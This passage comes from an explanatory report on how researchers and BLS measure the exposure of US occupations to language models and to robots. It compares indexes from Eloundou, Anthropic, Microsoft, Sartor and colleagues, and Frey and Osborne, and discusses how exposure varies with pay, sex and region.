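For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Some of the gap reflects slow adoption. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as directly exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no evidence of people using Claude for it. They suggest that legal limits, missing software, the need for human checking and the limits of the models can all hold back use.

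But part of the gap comes from the scoring method. If programmers used Claude for every task, but only as a helper, their observed exposure would be 50%. The score also leaves out work done with ChatGPT or other rivals. The 33% therefore probably understates how much of this work people do with AI, though it's a reasonable first estimate of how much they hand over to Claude.

The second of the three conditions will become a bigger problem over time. It gives a score of zero to any task that the raters considered out of reach in 2023, however often people use Claude for it. Such tasks make up only 3% of recorded use so far, but the share could grow as models learn to do things the raters didn't expect.

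High use doesn't prove that a task is exposed in Eloundou and colleagues' sense, either. In Mouchel and colleagues' sample, 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use were unexposed according to their fitted ratings. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or documentation, but the worker spends most of the time on something else, so Claude can help with the paperwork without coming close to halving the time the whole task takes.

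Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used records from Microsoft, their employer, in *Working with AI*. Their main sample is about 100,000 American conversations with the free chatbot Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. An LLM classified each conversation using the 332 intermediate work activities in their version of O\*NET, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. When a user asks for help with a broken computer, the user's activity is resolving a computer problem and the chatbot's is giving technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had no activities in common.

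They then score each occupation by adding up, over its activities,

(1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, otherwise 0) × completion × scope × importance.

Completion is the share of conversations in which the chatbot finished the user's task. Scope is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and importance is the activity's weight in the job. The final score is the average of two scores, one based on the users' activities and the other on the chatbot's, with physical tasks left out of the second.

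Interpreters and translators have the highest score, 0.49. Activities that pass the 0.05% threshold make up 98% of their work, completion is 88% and scope is 57%. Multiplying the three gives roughly the final score. Historians (0.46) and writers and authors (0.45) follow. The scores correlate at 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, so those 2023 predictions were a decent guide to what people would use a chatbot for a year later.

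Tomlinson and colleagues warn against reading the scores as shares of work, because the results depend heavily on the threshold for counting an activity as covered. Almost no workers would have half of their work covered if an activity had to make up 1% of use, but almost all would if the threshold were 0.01%. The ranking of occupations changes much less with the threshold. The same warning applies to Anthropic's 33%, since a different minimum number of uses would produce a different figure.

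Who uses the chatbot also affects the result. Cooks score zero on Anthropic's measure, which counts only work-related use. On Microsoft's, cooks and food preparation workers average 0.15, close to the 0.17 for lawyers and judges, probably because many people use Bing Copilot at home. Preparing food is one of the activities that pass the threshold, and Tomlinson and colleagues don't separate professional cooks from people who want a recipe for dinner.

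Old records can be misleading about particular jobs. Graphic designers would be in the top 3% of occupations on Microsoft's measure if it counted only the range of use, but they drop to the middle because Copilot often failed at visual design in 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues note that newer tools may do better. The scores also rose during the nine months of the study, mainly because people brought a wider variety of tasks to the chatbot, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that the AI has improved.

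| Measure | What the score is based on | Occupations at or near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | how closely language modelling relates to the abilities a job needs | telemarketers; teachers of English and of foreign languages at colleges |
| Eloundou and colleagues (human ratings, half credit) | whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes | survey researchers; writers and authors; interpreters and translators |
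| Anthropic | recorded work use of Claude, with more weight on automation | computer programmers; customer service representatives; data entry keyers |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | recorded use of Bing Copilot, and how well it did | interpreters and translators; historians; writers and authors |

Researchers who survey workers can cover every chatbot at once and ask people about their own jobs. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) introduces two survey-based indexes, one for occupations and one for tasks, and describes adoption at work as "widespread but shallow".

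### The official categories

In August 2026, BLS merged five measures into one classification of occupations. It used Felten and colleagues' 2021 index, the other three measures in the table, and a set of ratings by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou and colleagues' test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Within each source, replace every occupation's score with its percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. Eloundou and colleagues published six sets of scores, three from humans and three from GPT-4, so BLS took the median of the six ranks.
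2. Fill the gaps. Of 4,155 possible ranks (831 occupations times five sources), 211 were missing, and BLS predicted them from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.
3. Take the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two observed ranks.
4. Use a clustering algorithm, which groups occupations with similar pairs of medians, to sort them into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

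If an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.5, its median theoretical rank is 0.8 and its median observed rank is 0.6. The usual reason for using a median instead of an average is that outliers, such as the 0.3 here, have little effect on it.

The median, though, gives Eloundou and colleagues' test a lot of influence here. Two of the three theoretical sources use that test, and the median of three numbers never falls outside the range between any two of them. Felten and colleagues' index can therefore only affect where the result falls between the other two. Anthropic's measure also depends on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, through its second condition, so the five sources provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

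Percentile ranks also omit the amount of exposure, so the categories only show how exposed an occupation is relative to others. If LLMs became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same.

BLS lists several other limits. The theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 at the latest, and the observed ones may overrepresent early adopters. Most of the sources focus on language and leave out image and video generation. LLM-generated labels depend on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. All five sources treat an occupation's tasks, abilities or activities as independent of one another, so they miss bottlenecks, where a task that AI can't finish keeps a worker employed, as the dispute does for the depot clerk. The categories also don't separate automation from augmentation.

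The mid-2023 date is probably the most serious of these problems. The AI agent that Mouchel and colleagues tested can operate a browser and office software by itself, while the LLM that Eloundou and colleagues described needed added tools to do so. Such agents have probably helped some office jobs much more than others, so the ranks may no longer be right. For manual jobs, the dates matter less than the fact that none of the five sources tests what a robot could do. A job can therefore have low exposure in the BLS classification simply because it consists of physical work.

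## How is exposure to present-day robots measured?

Physical work needs its own measure of exposure, and the older robot scores are no longer good ones. Webb's patents mainly cover programmed machines for repetitive factory work, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot counts show where robots are already used but not where they could be used next. Neither is much help in assessing exposure to robots such as forklifts that steer themselves around busy warehouses.

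In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson give two reasons why physical AI could reach more jobs than older machines did. A robot that can handle new tasks, objects and places can do a wider range of work. It should also be cheaper to install and easier to program, which matters because the cost and time of fitting a robot into a workplace are major barriers today. The three describe this as only a promise so far. Humanoid robots, for example, have existed for decades but in their view have yet to do meaningful work with their hands.

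Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measure exposure to these newer robots, both using an LLM to do the rating. Sartor and colleagues adapt the method of Felten and colleagues (Seamans worked with both groups). They list the capabilities that robotics aims at and score occupations by the abilities those capabilities involve. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, scores tasks by whether existing robots can do them, a method similar to that of Eloundou and colleagues.

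### From robot capabilities to occupations

Felten and colleagues started with an existing list of AI applications, but Sartor and colleagues had to build their own list for robots from 78 academic, industry and government documents. Google's model Gemini processed each document separately, with instructions to extract only the categories used in that document. It then merged the results into 16 capabilities, grouped into eight domains. The manipulation domain has four capabilities: grasping, fine handling within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. Other domains cover moving over ground, planning a path, sensing touch, reasoning about a task and physically helping a person.

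Sartor and colleagues next linked these 16 capabilities to the 52 abilities in O\*NET, which makes 832 pairs. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B rated each pair 20 times on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related), five times each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. Sartor and colleagues averaged each pair's 20 ratings and divided by four to get a relatedness score between 0 and 1.

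The instructions told the model to assume the robot already has the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability, regulation and whether any present-day robot could perform at a human level. The score therefore measures which jobs physical AI would reach if it worked as hoped, not what today's robots can do.

The relatedness of ability *a* to robotics as a whole is the sum over the 16 capabilities:

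*R*(*a*) = Σ *X*(*c*, *a*),

where *X*(*c*, *a*) is the relatedness of capability *c* to ability *a*. For manual dexterity, the four manipulation capabilities each score 1, which makes 4. Physically helping a person adds 0.97, and the other eleven capabilities add about 2 between them, for a total of 7.00 out of a possible 16. Written expression gets 0.31, the lowest of all 52 abilities. Spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings, gets the highest total, 11.75.

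As in Felten and colleagues' index, an occupation's raw score is a weighted average over its abilities:

score of *o* = Σ *R*(*a*) × *w*(*a*, *o*) / Σ *w*(*a*, *o*).

The weight *w*(*a*, *o*) is the product of two O\*NET ratings, each divided by its maximum. The first is the importance of ability *a* in occupation *o*, rated from 1 to 5, and the second is the level of that ability the occupation requires, rated from 0 to 7.

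Suppose a hypothetical furniture mover needs only manual dexterity and written expression. Dexterity has an importance of 4 and a level of 3.5, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Written expression has an importance of 2 and a level of 1.75, so its weight is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The mover's raw score is (7.00 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.1) / 0.5, or about 5.7. A proofreader with the two weights swapped would score about 1.6.

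Sartor and colleagues then standardize the scores of all 774 occupations by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The standardized scores run from −2.38 to 2.11, with an average of 0.

Pile-driver operators rank first. Sewing machine operators, hand sewers, logging equipment operators and garment pressers come next, followed by drivers of forklifts and heavy trucks. Airline pilots are fourteenth. College teachers fill most of the bottom of the list, with teachers of foreign languages last. Telemarketers, who rank first on Felten and colleagues' LLM score, are third from the bottom on this list.

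The third-place ranking of hand sewers shows the effect of the assumption about capabilities. A robot would have to be good at handling cloth, which is soft and changes shape, and the rating model was instructed to assume that robots have this skill. Sartor and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat the scores as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. They also warn that the scores are only a ranking. A score of 2 doesn't mean that robots could do twice as much of a job as a score of 1, and no score can be converted into a share of tasks.

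When the same scores are averaged over the workers in each industry, logging, trucking and coal mining score highest and legal services score lowest. About 18% of workers are in industries more than half a standard deviation above the average, while 46% are in industries more than half a standard deviation below it, partly because schools and hospitals employ so many people. Among the larger states, Indiana and Kentucky have nearly a quarter of their workers in the highly exposed industries, about twice New York's share.

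### What the ranking depends on

To find out which capabilities affect the ranking most, Sartor and colleagues removed one at a time and recalculated it. Removing physical collaboration and assistance had the largest effect, but it moved the average occupation by only 2.5 percentile points. Movement over ground had the second-largest effect, at 1.9 points, and touch sensing had the smallest, at 0.4.

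The effects are small partly because capabilities overlap. Removing grasping lowers the total for manual dexterity only from 7 to 6, because the other three kinds of manipulation still count. Removing all four lowers it to 3. When Sartor and colleagues removed the whole manipulation domain, the average occupation moved 11.6 percentile points, and 36% of the most exposed tenth of occupations dropped out of that group. That is 2.5 times the combined effect of removing the four capabilities separately.

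These results depend partly on how finely the list divides each domain. Manipulation has four entries, while ground, air and water movement together have two, so manipulation gets more weight in the sum. In that sum, removing manipulation has about three times the effect of removing movement. When Sartor and colleagues instead averaged the capabilities within each domain, the two effects were almost equal, at 17.5 and 16.9 points. The test therefore doesn't show whether better hands or better mobility would expose more work. It also treats capabilities as separable, although a robot that can grasp a box but can't find its way to the shelf is of little use in a warehouse.

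The details about robots matter little to the ranking. Sartor and colleagues tested a simpler version that gave each of O\*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities (those that involve controlled movement) a relatedness of 1, and every other ability 0. This version ignores the 78 documents and all the LLM ratings, yet its ranking correlates at 0.93 with the full one. As with Felten and colleagues' scores, most of the ranking comes from how O\*NET divides work into physical and mental.

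The full version sometimes differs from the crude one for odd reasons. Static strength, the ability to lift and push heavy objects, has a relatedness of 3.51, less than half the figure for noticing that something is wrong. Stamina has 2.08. These figures are low, even though machines are strong and don't get tired, because an ability's total grows with the number of capabilities related to it, and only a few of the 16 have much to do with strength. As a result, dancers and fitness trainers score lower than in the crude version, while pilots and air traffic controllers, who rely on spatial orientation and depth perception, score higher.

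The ranking is still useful for broad comparisons, such as whether construction or insurance has more work that robots might one day do, but it's weak evidence for narrower ones, such as whether bricklayers are more exposed than roofers.

### Tasks that existing robots can do

Anthropic defines robots as "autonomous physical machines that sense and act". This includes self-driving cars as well as robot arms, so the definition is broader than the one used in older robot counts. The index covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, according to the journalist 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. An LLM rates whether robots that have already been demonstrated can do each physical task.

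The rating also takes account of where the robot can work, and 최 describes three possibilities:

- The robot can do the task only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line.
- It can do the task in a fairly orderly workplace, such as a warehouse.
- It can do the task even in an unpredictable place, such as a public road.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff weight tasks by the time they take and the number of people in each occupation, and find that physical tasks make up 46% of American working time. Robots can do 74% of that physical work in at least one kind of setting, which is 34% of all working time (0.46 × 0.74 = 0.34). Physical work that no existing robot can do accounts for another 12% of working time.

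Anthropic says robots can do most of the work in the 34% only in limited settings. The depot clerk from the earlier example spends 30% of the week moving goods. If a robot could move the same goods in a warehouse laid out for robots, that time would count as exposed, even if the clerk's own depot had narrow aisles and pallets left in the way. The depot would have to rebuild before it could use the robot. Cost is also a barrier, since robots are cost-competitive for just 0.3% of job tasks.

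Driving and warehouse jobs are among the most exposed. 최 reports that robots can do 97% of packers' work. Nursing and general repair are among the least exposed, because existing robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled places. Both involve delicate handling, and nurses also have to deal with patients.

Each occupation also gets a single score from 0 to 3, which, as Sartor and colleagues explain, is the average of its task ratings weighted by the time each task takes. Occupations with the same score can differ in where robots could do the work. Suppose a task earns one point if a robot can do it only in a place built for robots, two points if an orderly workplace is enough, and three if the robot can cope almost anywhere. A factory worker who spends 90% of the week on one-point tasks scores 0.9. So does a driver who spends 30% of the week on three-point tasks and the rest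 on work that no robot can do. Robots could do nearly all of the factory worker's job, but only in a new factory, while they could do less than a third of the driver's job without the employer having to rebuild anything. Predicting who will be affected soon therefore requires looking at the settings as well as the average.

A demonstration also doesn't show that a robot can do a task reliably every day. A robot that folds a shirt in a video may drop every tenth one, which would matter to a laundry. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed robot capabilities when Gemini 3 Pro was a current model. It found that robots performed best on the harder tasks only after extra training on data from that task, and that even then they weren't reliable enough for widespread commercial use. Companies had already given robots simpler tasks, such as warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation, which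 purpose-built systems did well. Robots have probably improved since that review.

For these reasons, Anthropic's index is best read as a measure of theoretical exposure, even though it is based on real machines. It is much stricter than Sartor and colleagues' measure, because a task counts as exposed only if somebody has built a robot that can do it.

### Fifty years of exposed jobs

Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in pay and employment than other jobs. This agrees with Webb's finding about robot patents and with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding about places that installed robots, although the three methods have little in common.

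The comparison is a useful check on the ranking, but it doesn't show that robots caused the losses. The exposed workers are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and such workers also fared worse for other reasons, including competition from Chinese imports. Webb's timing problem applies here too, since a robot that engineers first demonstrated in the 2020s can't have caused job losses in 1985.

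Exposure itself has grown slowly. Each year, according to Anthropic, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't do. The 2% applies to what is left, so the yearly gain shrinks over time. Robots can't yet do 26% of physical work. If the rate stayed the same, the share still out of their reach after *t* years would be

26% × 0.98^*t*.

The share of physical work that robots cannot do would fall from 26% to about 21% after ten years, and would halve in 34 years. Running the formula backwards for 50 years gives a share of about 71%, which would mean that robots in the 1970s could do about 29% of today's physical work. That seems high for the machines of the time, unless they could do most of that work only on purpose-built production lines.

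By this estimate, robots gain only about a quarter of a percent of all working time each year. But the figure may leave out some of the most important progress. When a robot that could work only on a special production line becomes able to do the same task in an ordinary warehouse, many more employers could use it, even though it can't do anything new. So the share of tasks that robots can do somewhere could rise slowly while the number of places where they can do them rises quickly. The 2% is also an average over decades in which most robots were programmed machines, so it would be a poor guide if physical AI made robots much more adaptable.

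### What an LLM rater can get wrong

An LLM learns about robots from text, including many press releases. It may count a skill that a robot showed only once, under ideal conditions, or miss a recent advance. It also has only a short description of the task, and "load trucks" could mean stacking identical boxes at a loading dock or carrying a piano down a staircase.

LLMs also differ in how they use rating scales. Sartor and colleagues repeated all their ratings with a second model, Qwen3-14B. The first model, GPT-OSS-20B, rarely gave a 3 and went to 4 instead, while Qwen3-14B rarely gave a 4. The correlation between the two models' ratings was 0.81 for individual pairs of capability and ability, but 0.98 for whole occupations, because averaging cancelled out most disagreements.

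The four professional roles made even less difference. Occupation scores from any two roles had a correlation above 0.998. This is weak evidence that the ratings are right, since the same model produced the ratings for all four roles and would probably repeat its mistakes in each. The 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks. If a version with no LLM ratings can come close to the same ranking, two sets of LLM ratings will almost inevitably produce similar rankings.

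A small comparison with human ratings is more informative. Seven people rated 50 of the 832 pairs without seeing the model's answers. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.76, so the order was similar. But they rated 82% of the pairs higher than the model did. The exceptions were mostly pairs that the model had rated 3 or above, where the human ratings averaged about half a point lower. Sartor and colleagues cite Lyu and Thompson, who found that LLMs judging other aspects of occupations also got the order roughly right but the level of the scores wrong.

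This matters more for Anthropic's index than for Sartor and colleagues' own. Sartor and colleagues claim only to rank occupations, and standardizing the scores removes any error that raises or lowers all of them equally. Anthropic's main results are percentages, 74% of physical work and 34% of working time. If its LLM set too low a bar for a successful demonstration, both figures are too high, even if drivers are correctly ranked above nurses. The historical comparison wouldn't reveal such an error, because exposed jobs would have fared worse than others whether robots could do 74% of physical work or 50%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

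Two other sets of scores give the ranking some support. Sartor and colleagues compared their scores with Anthropic's for all 774 occupations and found a correlation of 0.78, which rose to 0.87 when they averaged the scores within 22 broad groups of jobs. In a smaller set of 332 occupations, Webb's patent scores correlated at 0.79 with theirs and 0.70 with Anthropic's. Some of this agreement is expected, because any sensible measure of robot exposure would rank construction workers above lawyers.

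The two measures disagree about some occupations. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists score high on Sartor and colleagues' measure because their jobs need steady hands and sharp eyesight, but they score close to zero on Anthropic's because existing robots can do hardly any of their work. Bank tellers and casino cashiers score higher on Anthropic's measure than on Sartor and colleagues'. Their jobs demand little physical ability, but they involve handling cash, which machines have counted and dispensed for decades.

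## Do the measures point to the same occupations and the same workers?

Robots and LLMs mostly expose different occupations. Jobs that score high for one tend to score low for the other, and their workers differ in pay, education, sex and where they live. Nurses are among the few who score near the middle for both.

### Eight occupations compared

The table compares eight familiar occupations. The robot and language scores come from *How exposed is work to robotics?*, in which Sartor and colleagues matched their robot scores with Felten and colleagues' language scores for the 682 occupations that both cover. They standardized both sets of scores so that 0 is the average occupation, then averaged them within each of 22 job families. The next column gives theoretical LLM exposure by family, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with half credit for tasks that need extra software. Those figures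 come from Anthropic's study of Claude use and from Euronews (2026), which lists the families above 50%.

| Occupation | Robot score of its family | Language score of its family | Theoretical LLM exposure of its family | Result for the occupation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 1.12 | −1.33 | 50% or less | |
| Heavy truck driver | 1.01 | −0.73 | 50% or less | 7th of 774 on the robot score |
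| Hand packer | 1.01 | −0.73 | 50% or less | existing robots can do 97% of the work |
| Registered nurse | 0.06 | 0.12 | 60% | existing robots can do little of the work |
| Customer service representative | −0.69 | 0.69 | 90% | second-highest observed LLM exposure |
| Secretary | −0.69 | 0.69 | 90% | |
| Programmer | −1.11 | 1.45 | 94% | highest observed LLM exposure, 75% |
| Lawyer | −1.43 | 1.39 | 89% | |

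A family average can hide large differences between occupations. It groups truck drivers and hand packers with airline pilots, and nurses with dentists and surgeons.

These jobs ranked differently in their exposure to older technologies. Autor and Dorn's index counts driving as non-routine, so truck drivers looked fairly safe from the automation of routine tasks, but they are now close to the top of the robot ranking. Lawyers and programmers do mostly abstract work, which lowers their scores on Autor and Dorn's index, yet they belong to the two occupational families with the highest language scores.

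Secretaries and packers have less reason to be surprised by the newer technology, because older technology already threatened their jobs. Office software took over much routine clerical work before LLMs arrived, and material handlers were among the workers who lost the most jobs to industrial robots.

### An almost reversed order

Across the 22 families, Sartor and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.93 between the robot and language scores. A value of 1 would mean that both scores put the families in the same order, and −1 would mean exactly the reverse order. The standard formula is

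ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of families and *d* is the difference between a family's two ranks. Construction and extraction ranks 1st for robots and 22nd for language, so *d* is 21 and the family adds 441 to the sum. Healthcare practitioners rank 9th and 12th and add only 9. The sum over all 22 families is 3,422, which gives 1 − 20,532 / 10,626, or −0.93.

Part of this result comes from the method. Both scores are averages over the same 52 abilities, with weights that add up to 1, so an occupation with more weight on manual dexterity must have less on something else. If there were only two abilities, dexterity for robots and written expression for LLMs, the two rankings would be exact opposites whatever the jobs were like. A job that demands a lot of both would get a middle score on each. Scores like these are therefore bad at identifying occupations that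 robots and LLMs could both change a lot.

Tests of what LLMs can do suggest that the language half of the pattern is real all the same. Sartor and colleagues compare the language scores with results from Mertens and colleagues, who had workers judge LLM answers to tasks from their own line of work. For each family, two numbers matter:

- the share of tasks on which an LLM could save at least 10% of the time
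- the share of its answers to those tasks that workers would accept without editing

Their product is the share of all the family's tasks that an LLM can complete acceptably. It runs from 12% in construction and extraction to 52% in computer and mathematical work, and its ranking of the families correlates at 0.91 with the language scores.

Legal work is the main exception. It has the second-highest language score but ranks tenth on this test. An LLM could save time on 85% of legal tasks, but workers accepted 49.8% of its answers, the lowest rate of any occupation family, so the LLM completes only about 42% of legal tasks.

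Acceptance rates otherwise differ little, with a maximum of 69%, while the share of tasks on which an LLM could save time varies by a factor of five. So the gap between programmers and electricians comes mostly from how much of each job an LLM can help with, and only slightly from how well it does that part. Better models would raise the acceptance rates, but they might not change the order of the job families much. The acceptance rates are already out of date because they pool 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. The average across those models was 60%, but the best models had reached about 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

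On the robot side, the support comes from the agreement with Anthropic's task-based index.

### Why the robot measures disagree about repair work

The installation and repair family has a robot score of 0.92, the fifth-highest of the 22 occupational families. But Anthropic puts general repair among the jobs with low robot exposure.

The abilities involved explain the high score. Someone who repairs machines needs to notice that something is wrong, handle parts and keep a steady hand. All three abilities are among the eight that Sartor and colleagues found most related to robotics. Their ratings also assume capable robots, so a lack of robots that can do repairs couldn't lower the score.

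Repair is hard for existing robots largely because it requires using these abilities together, on an object that is different each time. To fix a leaking washing machine, for example, a repairer has to find the leak, reach behind the drum, and loosen a corroded clip without snapping it, then change the plan if it does snap. Sartor and colleagues don't lower their score for work that requires combining abilities. A tidy workshop would also help a robot less with repairing the washing machine than with packing boxes, because most of the variety is inside the broken machine.

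Electricians probably face a similar gap, at least when they work in existing buildings. Their occupational family has the highest robot score and the lowest language score in the comparison. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that plumbers are near the bottom of several AI-exposure rankings and that new US projections show growing demand for electricians through 2035. He calls this lower exposure, not immunity, because software can take over paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work. A low AI ranking is also very weak evidence about exposure to robots. An electrician reassured by one is assuming that robots will stay bad at electrical work, which is a separate assumption from LLMs being unable to do physical work.

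Driving and warehouse work score high on both robot measures, so the case that truck drivers and packers are exposed to robots is stronger than the case for electricians or repairers. The case for drivers and packers also does not rely on assumptions about skills that robots might acquire later.

### How much work is exposed to either technology?

Because robots and LLMs do different work, they cover much more together than either does alone. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time in the United States goes to tasks exposed to robots, LLMs or both. Robots account for 34%, so LLMs account for at least the other 46%. The LLM share is higher if some tasks are exposed to both, but Anthropic describes robots as doing work that LLMs cannot, which suggests that the overlap is fairly small.

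The remaining 20% is work that is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills today's robots lack. Physical work that no existing robot can do takes up 12% of working time. If LLMs can't help with any of that, the other 8% must be non-physical work that LLMs can't do either, presumably most of it with people. Anthropic's study of Claude use lists representing a client in court and pruning trees as examples of tasks beyond AI's reach. But Sartor and colleagues rank tree trimmers among the 20 occupations most exposed to robots, so by their ranking pruning is beyond the reach only of LLMs.

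Similar work is the least exposed overall on the abilities-based scores. Personal care and service (−0.06 for robots and −0.34 for language) and healthcare support (0.00 and −0.36) are the only two of the 22 families that score below average for both technologies, with at least one score below average by more than a rounding error. Both consist largely of looking after people in person.

The 80% includes tasks that an LLM only speeds up and tasks that a robot can do only in limited settings, so it's better read as the share of work that at least one of these technologies could change in some way, rather than the share that machines could take over. This suggests that few people have a job that neither would affect, though an average doesn't show exactly how few.

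### Pay and education

To see which kinds of work are exposed to robots, Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations by a characteristic such as pay, split them into 20 equal groups, and averaged the robot score in each group.

| Characteristic | Robot score in the lowest group | Robot score in the highest group | Rank correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pay | 0.23 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
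| Required education | 0.85 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Weight on creative abilities | 1.29 | −1.07 | −0.85 |
| Share of women | 1.11 | −0.48 | −0.55 |

Robot exposure falls as each of these rises. Felten and colleagues' language scores go the other way for pay, education and creative abilities.

Robot exposure has a noticeably weaker link with pay than with education. Some jobs near the top of the robot ranking pay well, including airline pilot and crane operator. Many of the worst-paid jobs involve serving or selling to people, and these have moderate or low robot scores. Food preparation and serving averages 0.22, personal care −0.06 and sales −1.00. Workers without a degree are therefore more likely than low-paid workers to have a robot-exposed job.

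The correlation with creative abilities is the least informative, though it looks the most impressive. Sartor and colleagues measure creativity as the share of an occupation's total ability weight that goes to originality and to finding different ways of grouping things. Both are mental abilities, so a job with a large share tends to have less weight left for physical ones. That alone would push the correlation well below zero.

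For LLMs, Anthropic used a household survey from August to October 2022 to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who had none. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The survey was done just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused these differences by changing who works where.

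The 47% figure covers jobs with very different pay. The highly exposed group includes programmers, but also customer service representatives and data entry keyers, who usually earn much less. The figure also leaves out the middle 45% of workers, and it can't be compared directly with the robot correlations, which give a rare occupation such as dredge operator the same weight as truck driving. The direction is still clear enough, since workers exposed to robots tend to have less education and lower pay, according to Anthropic's robot index.

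### Sex, race and age

Men are more exposed to robots and women to LLMs. In the occupations with the fewest women, the average robot score is 1.11, about the same as for construction as a whole. In the Claude comparison, the highly exposed group was 16 percentage points more likely to be female than the unexposed group.

This reverses part of an earlier finding by Webb, whose patent scores showed men in the occupations more exposed to AI, as well as to robots and software. The results probably differ because the studies cover different kinds of AI. Webb's AI patents covered uses like image recognition and fault prediction, which matter to engineers and plant operators. LLMs answer customers and process documents, and women hold a large share of the jobs that consist of this work.

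Differences by race are smaller for robots than for LLMs. Sartor and colleagues found that robot exposure falls modestly as an occupation's share of Asian workers rises, with no clear trend for white or Black workers. On Anthropic's measure of LLM exposure, the most exposed group was 11 percentage points more likely to be white than the unexposed group, and almost twice as likely to be Asian. Exposed workers were also older. The unexposed group includes dishwashers, bartenders and lifeguards, jobs that many people do early in their working lives.

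### Cities, states and countries

In the United States, 18% of workers are in industries with high robot exposure, while 43% are in industries with high AI exposure. The industries near the top of the AI ranking therefore employ far more people than those near the top of the robot ranking. This doesn't mean that AI can do more than twice as much work as robots, because both cutoffs are relative to the average industry, and a small industry such as logging counts as much towards that average as a huge one such as hospitals.

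The contrast between AI exposure and robot exposure is sharpest in large coastal cities. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries with high AI exposure and 62% are in industries with low robot exposure. Sartor and colleagues found similar patterns in Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. The share of workers in industries with high robot exposure is 7% in the District of Columbia, 28% in North Dakota and 31% in Wyoming.

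These numbers describe employers better than workers. A cleaner at an insurance company counts as working in an office industry, though the job is physical. The county scores are even less reliable in thinly populated areas, where one mine or sawmill can determine the result. The employment data are from 2019, so they miss any movement of office work out of the big cities since the pandemic.

The same reasoning can be extended to countries, but with more caution. In *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, Gmyrek plots an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The index assigns each occupation on an international list to one of six categories: not exposed, minimal exposure, or one of four levels of exposure. Because an occupation has the same category in every country, differences between countries can come only from their mix of jobs. A country with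 many office workers will look more exposed than a country of farmers. If women hold most of the clerical jobs, their exposure will be higher than men's, and that gap should be widest where clerical work is common.

Ranking countries by exposure to robots instead of LLMs would probably reverse the order. Farming, fishing and forestry has the second-highest robot score among the American job families and the third-lowest language score, so a poor country where most people farm would look highly exposed to robots and hardly exposed to LLMs. But low wages make it much harder for robots to compete on cost, so few farms there may ever buy one. The American scores also may not fit those farms, because they describe workers who often operate heavy machinery. The scores have the same problem with office jobs, because a secretary who keeps records on paper has far less use for an LLM than one who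 works at a computer all day.

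## Why did AI reach language work before physical work?

Most forecasters in the 2010s expected AI to reach physical work first. Economists and AI researchers thought machines would soon drive trucks, fold laundry and take over clerical work, while writing, programming and research would stay with people for decades. Webb, whose patent scores linked AI to high-wage jobs, was an exception. The errors in these forecasts give some evidence about why language came first.

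### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

The best-known forecast is by Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks. They measured each bottleneck with variables from O\*NET:

- **perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces
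- **creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- **social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

Together with machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. Taxi drivers, cashiers and data entry keyers got a 1, while lawyers, nurses and plumbers got a 0.

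They then trained a classifier, an algorithm that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the nine variables. It gives each occupation a score *f* for how automatable it is and converts the score into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Mathematicians have a score of −3, which gives 0.047.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half the labels, had it predict the other half, and repeated this 100 times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. But this shows only that the labels fit the nine variables. If the labellers were all wrong about creativity, the classifier would have learned their mistake.

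Frey and Osborne assessed 702 occupations and estimated that 47% of American employment was in those with a probability above 0.7 of being automatable. They thought machines could take over these jobs in perhaps a decade or two, but did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

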